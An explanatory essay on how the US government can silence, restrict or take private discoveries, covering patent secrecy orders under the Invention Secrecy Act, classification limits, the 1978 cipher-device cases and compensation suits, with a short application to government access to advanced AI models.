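# Secrecy orders and born-secret rules as state claims over private discoveries

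## Five things a state can claim over a private discovery

A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 withholds a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention. A born-secret rule goes further and treats information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. In the United States, "born secret" describes one reading of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Both laws let the federal government stop people from disclosing discoveries that it neither made nor paid for.

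These powers are exceptions to the ordinary rule that an American company owns what it invents with its own money and may publish it, sell it or leave it unused. Both laws raise the general question of what the state may demand when such a company finds something of military value. By 2026, this had become a practical question for the companies that build advanced AI models.

### The five claims

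A private discovery is an invention, finding or capability that someone arrives at without government money, a government contract or classified information. "Government control" of such a thing can mean any of five claims:

1. Disclosure to the state: the state has a right to hear of the discovery or to inspect it.
2. Silence: the owner keeps the discovery but may not tell others of it.
3. Restriction: the owner may not use, sell, export or give access to the discovery without permission.
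4. State use: the state uses the discovery itself, or makes the owner supply it.
5. Seizure: the state takes title, possession or operating command.

A state can make one of these claims without making the others, even those earlier on the list. Suppose a paint company develops, at its own expense, a coating that hides aircraft by absorbing radar waves. A law could require the company to send the Air Force a sample and the formula but leave it free to publish and sell. A different law could forbid anyone to publish a recipe for radar-absorbing paint. It would bind this company even if no official had heard of its coating, but the company could still sell the paint. An export rule could keep the paint in the country while letting the company's chemists publish the formula in a journal. The Air Force could use the coating on its own bombers and pay a royalty, leaving the rest of the company's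 business alone. The government could also take over the patent and publish everything so that any manufacturer could make the coating, which would be seizure without silence. Seizure does not guarantee disclosure either, because a government that took the factory might find that only a chemist who had just resigned knew the crucial step.

Real cases combine these claims, and the combination can change over time. The House Committee on Government Operations described one such case in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Conductron, a Michigan firm, made radar-absorbing ferrite tiles for the F-111 military aircraft. In November 1963 its patent application came under a secrecy order. The tiles themselves were classified Confidential, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they absorbed radar. Conductron could therefore supply the government but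 had to keep the technology secret, and by June 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap awaiting destruction. It told the Air Force then that the tiles would be ideal for certain commercial uses, such as anechoic chambers, which absorb echoes. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted more than four years longer, until February 1975.

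Conductron was a defence contractor, so this is an imperfect example of a private discovery. However, the ban on describing the invention outlasted the secrecy of the invention itself, which stayed in private hands throughout. Compensation law makes a similar distinction. Before 1951, as the committee noted, an inventor under a secrecy order could claim compensation only if the government used the invention. The 1951 Act let inventors claim separately for damage caused by the order itself.

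AI provides a current but weak example of disclosure to the state. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. The framework is voluntary, so strictly speaking this is a request, and the order bars agencies from using its language to make developers clear their models with the government in advance. The White House discussed the evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A developer that agrees gives up 30 days' exclusive knowledge of its model and keeps the right to sell,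 describe and run it.

### The parts of an AI capability

The radar coating was a simple case because a tin of paint is one object and its formula fits on a page. An AI company's capability, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts, has no single location.

The first thing a state can claim over an AI discovery is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up an AI model. Weights are stored as files, and a trillion of them, at one or two bytes each, fit on a drive that a person can carry. The second is the code, which includes the software that spreads the model over many chips and answers requests, the software that lets it operate other programs, and the filters that make it refuse certain uses. The third is the training methods, which include the choice of data, its order, the rewards for good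 answers, and a long record of what did not work. Some of this is written down, but much of it is not. The fourth is the computing hardware, specialised chips in data centres that often belong to a cloud provider rather than the AI developer. The fifth is the staff, who know why the training methods were chosen and what they would try next.

A claim on one part can leave the others unaffected. A government with a copy of the weights, suitable chips and the code to run them could use the model and adapt it. But it would not learn from this how to train the next one, and its copy would soon be outdated because developers replace their best models within months. Taking the data centre would give the government chips that can run any model, but a developer with a second copy of the weights could rent machines elsewhere. A secrecy order on training methods would still let the developer sell the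 finished model, and researchers could still publish how they built it under a ban on selling access, unless the ban covered that too. A government can forbid staff to talk and can offer them jobs, but it has no easy way to compel good research from people who would rather leave.

When the state copies a company's weights, the company still has its own copy, so both can use them indefinitely. But any computing time the state takes on the company's chips is time the company loses.

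A state's claim on one part of a discovery can accidentally affect another. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Business Standard column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* pointed out that many of the people working on those models at Anthropic were not US citizens, and argued that the instruction amounted to telling the company to switch off its latest product. If that is right, a restriction on who could use the models also affected the people developing them.

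### Patents and trade secrets

A government can make little use of most of these claims if it does not know the discovery exists. Whether it finds out depends partly on how the owner protects the discovery, and the two usual methods are nearly opposite.

With a patent, the state gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention for a limited term, in the United States normally 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the Patent Office publishes the description. A trade secret is valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It requires no application or examination, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. The law gives the owner a remedy against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who has the same idea independently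 or who buys the product and works out how it was done.

How useful the second method is therefore depends on how much people can learn from the product. The committee's report describes another paint, HP-15, a copper-based coating the Navy developed during the Second World War. It let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, where before they had docked about every six months. The Navy's patent counsel testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy him to analyse and make it within any reasonable time. He thought a patent application for the same paint would deserve a secrecy order because it "is a book which tells the complete ..." Conductron's tiles were the reverse case, because the worry was that a laboratory could work out the secret from the tiles themselves.

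A developer can sell access to an AI model over the internet while keeping the weights and training methods inside the company. Customers send questions and get answers. Rivals can learn something by collecting those answers in bulk, but the developer can still build a large business on trade secrets without ever filing a full description of the model with anyone.

The difference between patents and trade secrets matters to the state because a patent applicant voluntarily gives a government office a full description of the discovery, so the state doesn't have to demand it. The owner of a trade secret files no such description. The House committee described inventors outside defence as having to choose between giving their discoveries to the public without ownership protection and seeking a patent at the risk of government confiscation. It left out the option of using the discovery secretly,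 which is open to anyone whose product doesn't reveal how it is made.

### Where ordinary classification stops

The US government generally cannot classify a dangerous private discovery, because successive presidents have limited classification to information in which the government has some stake of its own. Classification in the United States rests almost entirely on executive orders, a president's directives to the executive branch. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* notes that information on nuclear weapons is the most notable exception to this reliance on executive orders.

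Apart from the Atomic Energy Act, President Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) was the only basis for classifying anything. Paragraph 1-603, which the House committee quoted, covered products of non-government research and development. If a product did not draw on classified information its developer had previously had access to, officials could not classify it "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in the product." Under that rule, the Air Force could have classified the radar coating only after buying rights in it.

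The White House revoked Carter's order in April 1982. The rules now in force are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed; the Information Security Oversight Office, which issues guidance on the classification system, still cited it as the governing order in August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying information in the first place:

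- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The information is something that the US government owns, produced, had others produce for it, or has under its control.
- It belongs to a listed category, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

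A radar coating or a model unusually good at breaking into computers would easily meet the third and fourth conditions. The second condition, that the government have a stake in the information, is the obstacle. The order also includes this requirement in its definition of "information", so knowledge in which the government has no stake falls outside the scheme.

This differs somewhat from Carter's rule, because "control" is a looser idea than a proprietary interest and Order 13526 does not define it. The White House's 1995 order, since revoked, defined control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. A private discovery could hardly qualify under that definition, because no agency originated it. Without a definition, an agency has some room to argue. If a developer gives the government a copy of a model to test before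 release, the government may classify its own test results, because it produced them. Whether the copy on the government's machines is "under the control" of the government is arguable. It seems much harder to apply the phrase to the original on the company's machines, since the order makes control a condition of classifying and does not let the government gain control by classifying.

A government contractor, licensee or grantee that originates information it believes requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An AI developer that sells to the government could come under this duty. But the agency's decision is still subject to the four conditions, so work the developer did for itself, with its own money, should not be open to classification. The order's sanctions, which range from reprimand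 to loss of access to classified information, apply only to federal personnel and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees.

At least one agency has run into this limit. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that in the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect details of how commercial reactor operators guarded their plants and fuel shipments against sabotage. Carter's order allowed the commission to classify government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials, but the operators' security plans, however sensitive, were not a government programme. The commission therefore asked Congress for a statute, and Congress passed one in 1980.

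The government likewise needs an act of Congress to silence the owner of a private discovery, unless the owner agrees to keep quiet. Two general statutes give it this power. The Invention Secrecy Act works through patent applications, and paragraph 1-603 of Carter's order expressly left that Act unaffected. The Atomic Energy Act works through Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear information whether or not the government owns it. Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to that Act.

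## How a patent secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act is in sections 181 to 188 of federal patent law. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens applications for inventions that might matter to national security and issues the secrecy orders, but the defence agencies decide whether an inventor must keep an invention secret.

### From filing to order

The process starts when someone files a patent application of any kind, including provisional applications, which inventors use to secure an early filing date. The applicant may not know that the invention has a military use. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the standard form has a secrecy-order box to tick, but neither the form nor the regulation behind it explains what might count as a threat.

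Patent Office staff with security clearances then compare the application with the Patent Security Category Review List, in which the defence agencies describe the technologies that concern them. Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner for Patents, said in a court declaration that a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 employees in the Commissioner's office do this work. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes the declaration.

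The current list is secret. According to Nestor, the last version whose entries can be read dates from 1971. It includes chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats, noise devices for psychological warfare, solar cells, and any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result or results." The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that collects the programme's records, reports that the agencies wanted to see any solar cells that were more than 20% efficient. The government released a 2009 version but blacked out everything below the broad headings. The headings are the same as in 1971, though the entries under them may have changed a good deal.

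The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, which can mean full ownership or only a share of the rights. If it does, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order when the agency with the interest believes that disclosure "might" harm national security. If it has none, and the Commissioner thinks disclosure might be detrimental, he shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department (successor to the Atomic Energy Commission) and any other agency the President has designated. If one of those agencies concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, the result is a John Doe order, so called because staff at the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, the military body that handles these referrals, called such inventors "John Does."

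The House Committee on Government Operations obtained figures for each stage in fiscal 1979. The Patent Office received 107,409 applications and referred 4,829 to the agencies, which asked for 243 orders. Of these, 200 were for applications already marked classified when they arrived, so they came from the government or its contractors. The owners of the other 43 applications, about one in every 2,500 received, may not have expected an order.

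The statute does not define "detrimental." The Federation of American Scientists regards it as a lower standard than the "damage" to national security that an official must expect before classifying a document. Formally, the head of the agency decides what is detrimental, but the House committee found that the Defense Department had delegated that decision far down the ranks. The Patent Office cannot refuse an agency's request for an order. It can try to dissuade the agency by showing that someone has already published the invention, but the committee found that it could do little more.

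### What an order forbids, and how it ends

An order covers the invention itself, in any form, as well as the application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), part of the Patent Office's manual for examiners, the owner may not describe the invention to anyone who did not know of it before the date of the order, including the owner's employees, unless the order or a later permit allows it. If the owner has already told a US citizen in the United States, the owner must warn that person about the order and its penalties. If the owner has told a foreigner, the owner must not mention the order to that person and must report the conversation to the Patent Office. The manual gives no reason, but a warning would reveal which ideas the US military takes seriously.

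The Patent Office continues to examine the application. If the examiner finds the invention patentable, the Patent Office tells the owner that it would grant a patent if not for the order, and then holds the application. Patent Office officials told the House committee that an order stays in force until it lapses or the agency withdraws it, even if the applicant has abandoned the application.

Orders last one year. The agency that asked for the order can renew it each year, without limit, by notifying the Patent Office that the national interest still requires secrecy.

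An owner who wilfully discloses the invention risks a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both. Under section 182 the Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned from the moment of the violation. The owner then forfeits all claims against the government based on the invention, including compensation.

An inventor could otherwise avoid a secrecy order by applying in another country first, so U.S. Code sections 184 and 185 restrict foreign filing. Someone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent on it, unless six months have passed since a US filing without a secrecy order. Filing in the United States counts as a request for the licence. Anyone who files abroad without a required licence can lose the right to a US patent, although the Patent Office can grant a licence afterwards if the mistake was honest. USPTO's *Agency Information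 Collection Activities* (2025) estimates 144 petitions a year for these retroactive licences and 6,948 for expedited licences where there is no US application, so the government sees many inventions whose owners have not yet asked it for a patent.

The owner can ask the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. If the agency refuses, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The statute provides only for the appeal; the Patent Office added the petition by regulation. The House committee objected that Congress had considered this extra step in 1951 and struck it from the bill. An official replied that it was in the applicant's interest to have the matter decided at the "lowest qualified administrative level."

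Patent Office records showed only three appeals to the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each order ended before the Secretary ruled. The office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and about 20 to loosen one, according to the USPTO notice. More than 6,000 orders are in force, but most owners have no reason to petition because they are the government or work for it.

### Three types of order

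How much an order hurts depends heavily on its type. The Patent Office's manual lists three:

- Type I is for unclassified technology with military or space uses that the United States controls as an export. It also lets the owner seek patents in 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States.
- Type II is for classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle the invention like any other classified material.
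- Type III is for everything else, including classifiable material whose owner has no such agreement. The owner may tell nobody without written consent, although the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that the owner of an invention under a Type I order could make and sell it in the United States, and abroad with any required export licence, as long as everyone involved knew of the order. In effect, the owner had to obey the export rules and not publish the invention. Reviewers used Type III orders for information they would have classified for its content but could not, because the government had no known property interest in the invention.

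The same document shows a weakness in the legal basis for Type I orders. The Defense Department modelled them on a law that lets it withhold export-controlled data it possesses or controls, but applied the procedure to all patent applications, including those it did not possess or control. The Act's test for a private inventor's application is whether disclosure would be detrimental to national security. Under the guidelines, reviewers instead had to check whether export rules covered the technology, which is easier to establish and may lead to a different result.

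### From wartime measure to standing power

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in October 1917, but only while the United States was at war. It removed that condition in 1940, and in 1942 it extended the power for the duration of the Second World War. Under the 1917 and 1940 laws, the Commissioner of Patents decided whether secrecy was necessary. The 1951 Act gave that decision to the defence agencies.

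Congress passed the 1951 Act because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the government's wartime powers and lift the existing secrecy orders, just as fighting in Korea was creating demand for new orders. The Act limited each order to one year unless renewed, but any order in force during a national emergency would last until six months after the emergency ended. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, and it continued until September 1978, when a 1976 statute ended it. Agencies therefore did not have to reconsider any order for 27 years, until March 1979. When they reviewed the orders, they renewed about 3,300. One covered a 1933 application that had been under an order since 1947, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes.

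According to the House committee, the number of secrecy orders in effect was 3,435 in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958, then ranged between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. The 1979 review reduced it to its lowest level since 1951, but it has since climbed back. The recent figures below come from the Patent Office through the Federation of American Scientists and, for 2020 onwards, from the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

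| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Only weaker sources cover fiscal 2025. The web article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, dated 2024 but evidently updated since, gives 6,543 orders in effect, 102 new and 30 rescinded. A video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total and also reports 18 new John Doe orders. The figures are at least consistent with the 2024 table, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

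New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force requested 113, up from 43. The table doesn't include reasons for the increase. The John Doe column is also odd, because it falls to 1 in 2022 and to 0 in 2024, a year with 102 new Type III orders from the Defense Department. Both 2024 figures could be right, since a university with Navy funding but no security agreement could receive a Type III order without being a John Doe. But the low John Doe counts are not good evidence that the agencies have stopped silencing private inventors. A figure of about 50 orders a year, which IPWatchdog also reports, fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024.

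### Two cipher devices

Two orders from 1978 did more than any others to make the programme publicly known, and the NSA was behind both.

George Davida, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device that used advanced mathematics to protect computers from intruders. The foundation that manages the university's patents applied to patent it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order by post. They and everyone else who knew of the device had to keep it secret or risk prison, and Davida could discuss his work only with agents of the US government. Frank Cassell, then an assistant chancellor at the university, told Congress that the order did not explain how the device related to national security, how long the restriction would last or how to appeal.

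The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation, which had supported Davida's research with a grant. Before the director answered, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. On 15 June a one-paragraph notice rescinded the order. The NSA's director said that if Davida had simply published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

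The grant makes Davida a doubtful example of a private discoverer and the order harder to defend. If the grant gave the government a property interest in the device, only the National Science Foundation could have asked for an order, according to the House committee's reading of the Act. If the government had no such interest, the NSA had to find that disclosure "would" be detrimental, but by Cassell's account the order stated only that it "might be."

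Carl Nicolai's case was more clearly private. Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler to give ordinary people private conversations over telephones and citizens' band radios. They hoped to sell it cheaply to the public. They applied for a patent in the autumn of 1977 and received a secrecy order the following spring, which barred them from marketing the device. Nicolai also went to the press, and the government lifted the order that autumn, after about half a year.

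In both cases the government backed down within months, but only after publicity, which is hard to get for an inventor who fully obeys an order. Davida's university could complain publicly that an order existed without explaining how the device worked. Complaining publicly is less useful to an inventor who has no institution's support and no story that would interest a newspaper.

The NSA director's remark about journals also pointed to a gap in the Act. University researchers had begun to publish strong new ciphers in the mid-1970s, and secrecy orders did not apply to those who did not seek patents. The director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, argued publicly that such papers could harm national security and called for a dialogue with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group with members from the main mathematical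 and computing societies. The House committee devoted a separate part of its December 1980 report to public cryptography.

Early in 1981 the study group recommended a voluntary system. Authors could choose to send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication, and could refuse if the agency asked them to change or withhold a paper. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any restraint on research outside government. The NSA went ahead with the reviews, which let it see papers that the Act would never have brought to it and gave it some influence over their authors.

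### The order against the five claims

An owner discloses an invention to the government by filing a patent application, so one who keeps it as a trade secret instead may never be affected by the Act. The foreign-filing rule narrows this choice somewhat, because an American inventor who wants a patent in any country must first let the US government review the invention.

A secrecy order under the Act is meant to prevent disclosure of an invention. It applies to everyone who knows of the invention through the applicant, and it can last for decades.

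The third claim, restriction, is mostly a side effect of the ban on disclosure. The Act does not expressly forbid the owner to use or sell the invention, but few people will invest in, build or buy something without learning how it works. David Pelton Moore, who invented a rubber-based explosive, told the House committee that the United Mine Workers had been interested in financing its production before an order arrived in March 1956. The order lasted about a year and, he said, "totally ended" their interest.

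A Type III order can fairly be described as blocking most sales, at least where the owner has no permit, but a Type I order is much milder and permits ordinary sales. Private inventors do receive Type I orders. In fiscal 2020 there were 21 John Doe orders and only 11 new orders of any type other than Type I, so at least ten of the 21 must have been Type I.

A secrecy order does not give the government a right to use the invention. USPTO warns applicants not to take an order as a sign that the government has adopted the invention or even considers it valuable. Under the regulations in force in 1980, agency staff who inspected an application had to agree in writing to use what they learned only to administer the Invention Secrecy Act. If the government does use the invention, the owner can claim payment under section 183 of the Act.

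The application remains the owner's property under a secrecy order, so the order is not a seizure. If the order ends and the invention is patentable, the owner receives the patent. The penalty of abandonment ends the owner's patent rights but does not transfer them to the government. When the House committee wrote of "confiscation", it was describing how the order can feel to an inventor whose market has gone, not a loss of title.

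### The argument over the power

The defence agencies' case is that a foreign military can follow a published patent as easily as anyone else. Waiting for war before imposing secrecy would be too late because, in words that Nestor quotes from the House report, "inventions useful in war are made and developed during times of peace." The agencies can also point out that they rarely use the power on outsiders, since most orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists, cover work that the government paid for.

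This seems persuasive as an argument for having some power of this kind. It is weaker as a defence of the power Congress created, which is the target of most of the House committee's criticisms. The committee found that Congress had never stated a reason for peacetime secrecy orders. The emergency clause had let Congress postpone the question in 1951, and the power then became permanent by default. The standard is "subjective and absolute", since an agency's opinion is final until the agency changes it. Until April 1980 the form did not tell the inventor which agency had asked for the order, and Moore never found out who had asked for his.

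The committee thought such a loose standard would lead to inconsistent decisions over time, and it gave the Navy's hull paints as an example. The Navy's counsel had thought a patent application for the paint HP-15 would deserve a secrecy order. Years later, the Navy developed another paint, which could keep barnacles off for up to five years. It took out three patents on compounds of that type, advertised them and signed up 24 licensees, all without a secrecy order. The Act did not require the Navy to explain the change, though it may have had good reasons for it.

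More recently, Nestor has argued that the Invention Secrecy Act has become easier to avoid because the America Invents Act, a patent reform that took effect in 2013, gives inventors more room to publish first and file within a year. A secrecy order achieves little once an invention is in print. The reform's effect is probably modest, because American law already had a one-year grace period. Inventors who want foreign patents also still have good reason to file before disclosing their inventions, since many other countries do not offer as generous a grace period.

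### Whether a court has ever tested an order

In 1980, the House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the Act against the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A secrecy order looks like a prior restraint, a legal ban imposed before publication, and American courts presume that such bans are invalid. The committee's finding still appears to hold on the public record. Nestor searched two legal databases in March 2025 and found only two relevant cases that raised a First Amendment claim, neither of which produced a ruling on the substance of the claim.

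In the more serious of the two cases, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had it placed under a secrecy order. They sued in 2014. By the time the court ruled in September 2015, the order was no longer in effect, so the court held that their injury was in the past and that they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. They later settled their claim for money. In the other case, a man representing himself never identified a secrecy order.

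A third plaintiff, Farag, sued because the government would not impose a secrecy order on his application. He claimed to have a cheap and fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs. In 2007 the court held that the danger of someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized" to give him standing.

Nestor explains that timing makes the Act hard to challenge. While an order is in force, the inventor cannot describe the invention in open court, and the government may ask the judge to dismiss the case because it would expose state secrets. Once the agency lifts the order, the inventor no longer has standing to ask a court to declare it unlawful. The remaining option is a suit heard in closed court while the order is in force. In *Halpern v. United States*, a 1958 case about compensation, a federal appeals court accepted that a closed hearing was possible if it ran no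 serious risk of revealing military secrets. A court may have heard a free-speech claim under seal, in which case no database search would find it.

If such a claim did reach judgment, the government could argue that the inventor accepted the risk of secrecy by applying for a patent and could otherwise have published freely. The Patent Office's rule that a secrecy order survives abandonment of the application weakens this argument, because inventors cannot regain the freedom to publish by withdrawing their applications.

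## Government use of secret inventions and what owners are paid

An agency such as the Army can use a secrecy order to stop an inventor from describing an invention to anyone. While the order is in force, the agency can do nothing with the application or start building the device. In section 183 of the patent law, Congress promised to pay owners for both the secrecy and the government's use. Owners have rarely collected for secrecy alone. The largest payments on record were for use, much of it after the order had ended.

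### The claim under section 183

The right to claim compensation belongs to the applicant whose patent the order holds back, or to whoever has since acquired the invention. Under the text on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, the right begins when the Patent Office tells the applicant that only the order is preventing a patent, and ends six years after the patent issues. The owner applies to the agency that asked for the order and can claim for the damage it caused, the government's use of the invention, or both. Someone who made the invention as a full-time government employee has no claim.

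The starting date can come years after the application. Otto Halpern, who had found a way to hide objects from radar, applied for a patent in March 1945 and got his notice in July 1951, according to Judge Waterman's opinion in *Halpern v. United States* (1958). James Linick, an engineer who designed shells that could correct their course in flight, applied in February 2002 and got his in December 2007, according to Judge Wheeler's opinion in *Linick v. USA* (2012). An inventor whose application fails examination never gets the notice and has nothing to claim.

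The agency can settle a claim in full. If the two sides cannot agree, it may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers just, and the owner may sue for more. According to the text on govinfo, the owner can sue in either the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, or the federal district court where the owner lives.

Suppose an inventor under a secrecy order claims $1 million, and the Army values the claim at $400,000. He can settle for $400,000. If he refuses, the Army may pay him at most $300,000, and he can sue for more. If the court puts just compensation at $600,000, it awards another $300,000. If it agrees with the Army, he gets the remaining $100,000, probably after several years and a large legal bill. The Army may also deny the claim and pay nothing, because the statute permits the partial payment but does not require it. An inventor who is short of money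 therefore has a good reason to accept the Army's figure.

The owner can also skip the agency, wait for the patent to issue, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The text of the 1951 Act released by the NSA lets the government raise, on either route, any defence it could raise in an ordinary suit over its use of a patent. One such defence is that the patent should never have issued, so an owner who has waited years for a patent may have to defend its validity to be compensated for the delay.

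### Twenty-nine claims

Defense Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the department had received 29 administrative claims since 1945. It had denied ten, settled three before anyone sued, and settled five during litigation. Five more were in court, five were still pending, and one was the subject of a private relief bill, a bill in Congress to benefit a named person.

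The committee put this at about one claim for every thousand secrecy orders that the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board had requested. The board had requested over 41,000 orders in 40 years, so the true figure is nearer one in 1,400. This does not show whether the other owners suffered losses. Most orders covered applications from the government or its contractors, who often had little to complain about. In fiscal 1979, about 18% of new orders covered applications from others. If that share had held throughout, there would still have been only about one claim for every 250 such orders.

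The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real." It thought agencies had little incentive to settle and could demand nearly as much evidence from a claimant as they could obtain in a lawsuit. It could not say how much agencies had paid in total because neither the board nor the Patent Office kept track.

The two large settlements it described both went to big companies, for radar inventions that had been under secrecy orders from 1941 to 1945. International Telephone and Telegraph settled in 1961 for $1 million for past claims, plus a licence worth up to $300,000 a year for five years and up to $200,000 a year for the next seven. General Electric settled in 1977 for $400,000 and sold the government a permanent licence for $875,000. Both claims included infringement after the patent issued. The Army's lawyers told the committee that this was typical, and that damage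 from the order itself was often a small part of the total.

The defence agencies argued that when the government is the only possible buyer for an invention, a secrecy order causes no damage unless the government uses the invention. On this view, the only possible customer knew about the invention and did not want it, so the owner has lost no sales and any figure for the loss would be guesswork.

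This argument has some merit, but it treats the government as a single customer, and an order can stop the owner from approaching the parts of the government most likely to buy. Conductron, whose radar-absorbing tiles were already in a military aircraft, told the Air Force that it saw numerous other military uses for them but could not tell most engineers in government and industry that such a material existed. Contractors and allied governments are also possible customers for many military inventions. The committee noticed another inconsistency, between the Patent Office's position that a secrecy order still covered an invention after the applicant abandoned the application and the defence agencies' position that an invention had no recognisable value to compensate until an examiner had found it patentable.

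### Proving that silence cost something

The courts have been fairly generous about who may sue under section 183 and strict about what they must prove.

Halpern's case let owners sue while their secrecy orders were still in force. In 1941 he had taken his idea to the government's wartime research office, which sent him to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under his contract there, he kept ownership of the original discovery. The government imposed the secrecy order in May 1945, and it was still in force when he sued in April 1956, after the Defense Department and the three services had denied his claims. The government argued that he had to wait until the order ended, and that a trial would in any case expose state secrets.

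The appeals court rejected both arguments in 1958. Waterman wrote that Congress could not have meant to create a right that existed only at officials' discretion. The government could not use its state-secrets privilege to end the suit if the trial judge heard the case in private. The court decided only whether Halpern could sue, not how much he should receive.

James Constant's case extended the right to sue but showed that the right could be worth little. Constant, a radar expert, had invented a coded label that a radar could read from a passing vehicle. He applied for a patent in September 1969 and was under a secrecy order for 15 months from May 1970. The order ended before the Patent Office was ready to grant the patent, and the government argued that he had no claim because the order had caused no delay. In 1980 Judge Davis, writing for the Court of Claims, held that Constant could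 sue anyway, because Congress had meant to compensate all inventors who could prove that an order had harmed them. But he would need evidence of actual damage, since Congress had heard repeated assurances in 1951 that the government would not have to pay for speculative losses.

Constant did not have that evidence. He was the only witness at his trial in October 1981, and the court dismissed the case. In *Constant v. United States*, Judge Seto reviewed each lost opportunity. Two banks had refused him loans without mentioning the order, one of them after only four days. No company wrote that the order had affected its decision. The Association of American Railroads did return his proposal because of the order, six days after he told it about the order. However, American railroads had already adopted a rival optical system in 1967, and by July 1971 about 92% of the freight cars in one sample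 carried its labels. After the order ended, the Port of New York Authority invited Constant to demonstrate his system on buses, but he could not build a prototype in time.

The result seems right on this evidence. The case also shows how hard the test is to meet. The railroads' letter was about the best document an inventor could hope for, but it did not help him because he had no proof that they would otherwise have paid for his study.

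Linick's claim had stronger support because he had sold earlier patents on steerable shells to Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, for $2 million in 1995. He asked for $2.5 million for three later applications under secrecy orders. In March 2008 he filed a claim with the Army over the first of these orders.

The Army gave no substantive answer until February 2011, after he had sued. Wheeler ruled against him because he had been free to market the technology from 1997 until the first secrecy order arrived in August 2002, and had found no serious buyer. Four American companies, two German companies and the Army's munitions engineers had shown little or no interest. An Army patent lawyer testified that the Army did not want to develop the inventions and only wanted to keep them from others.

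Linick had those five years to test the market. An inventor who receives an order soon after filing has no record of market interest, and the order prevents him from creating one. The plaintiff in *Weiss v. United States* (2001) complained that the Air Force would license him to seek patents in Europe or Canada only if he first gave up any claim for damage from the order. He also lost, because he had no evidence that anyone had ever wanted to license his invention. The Damnjanovics did receive money for their missile defence invention, but through a settlement, which set no standard for how much inventors should be compensated for secrecy.

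### When the government uses the invention

An owner who claims payment for use does not face the problem of having no customer, because the government is the customer. In *Farrand Optical*, a company had shared its engineering information on a gun sight with a second manufacturer at the government's request, and the Air Force bought sights from that manufacturer. Dignan reports in *Patents* that the company won more than $650,000 before an appeals panel reversed the judgment in 1962, holding that the company had sued in the wrong court. The full appeals court then split equally, and Judge Moore later explained that this left the company's right to sue in the district court intact.

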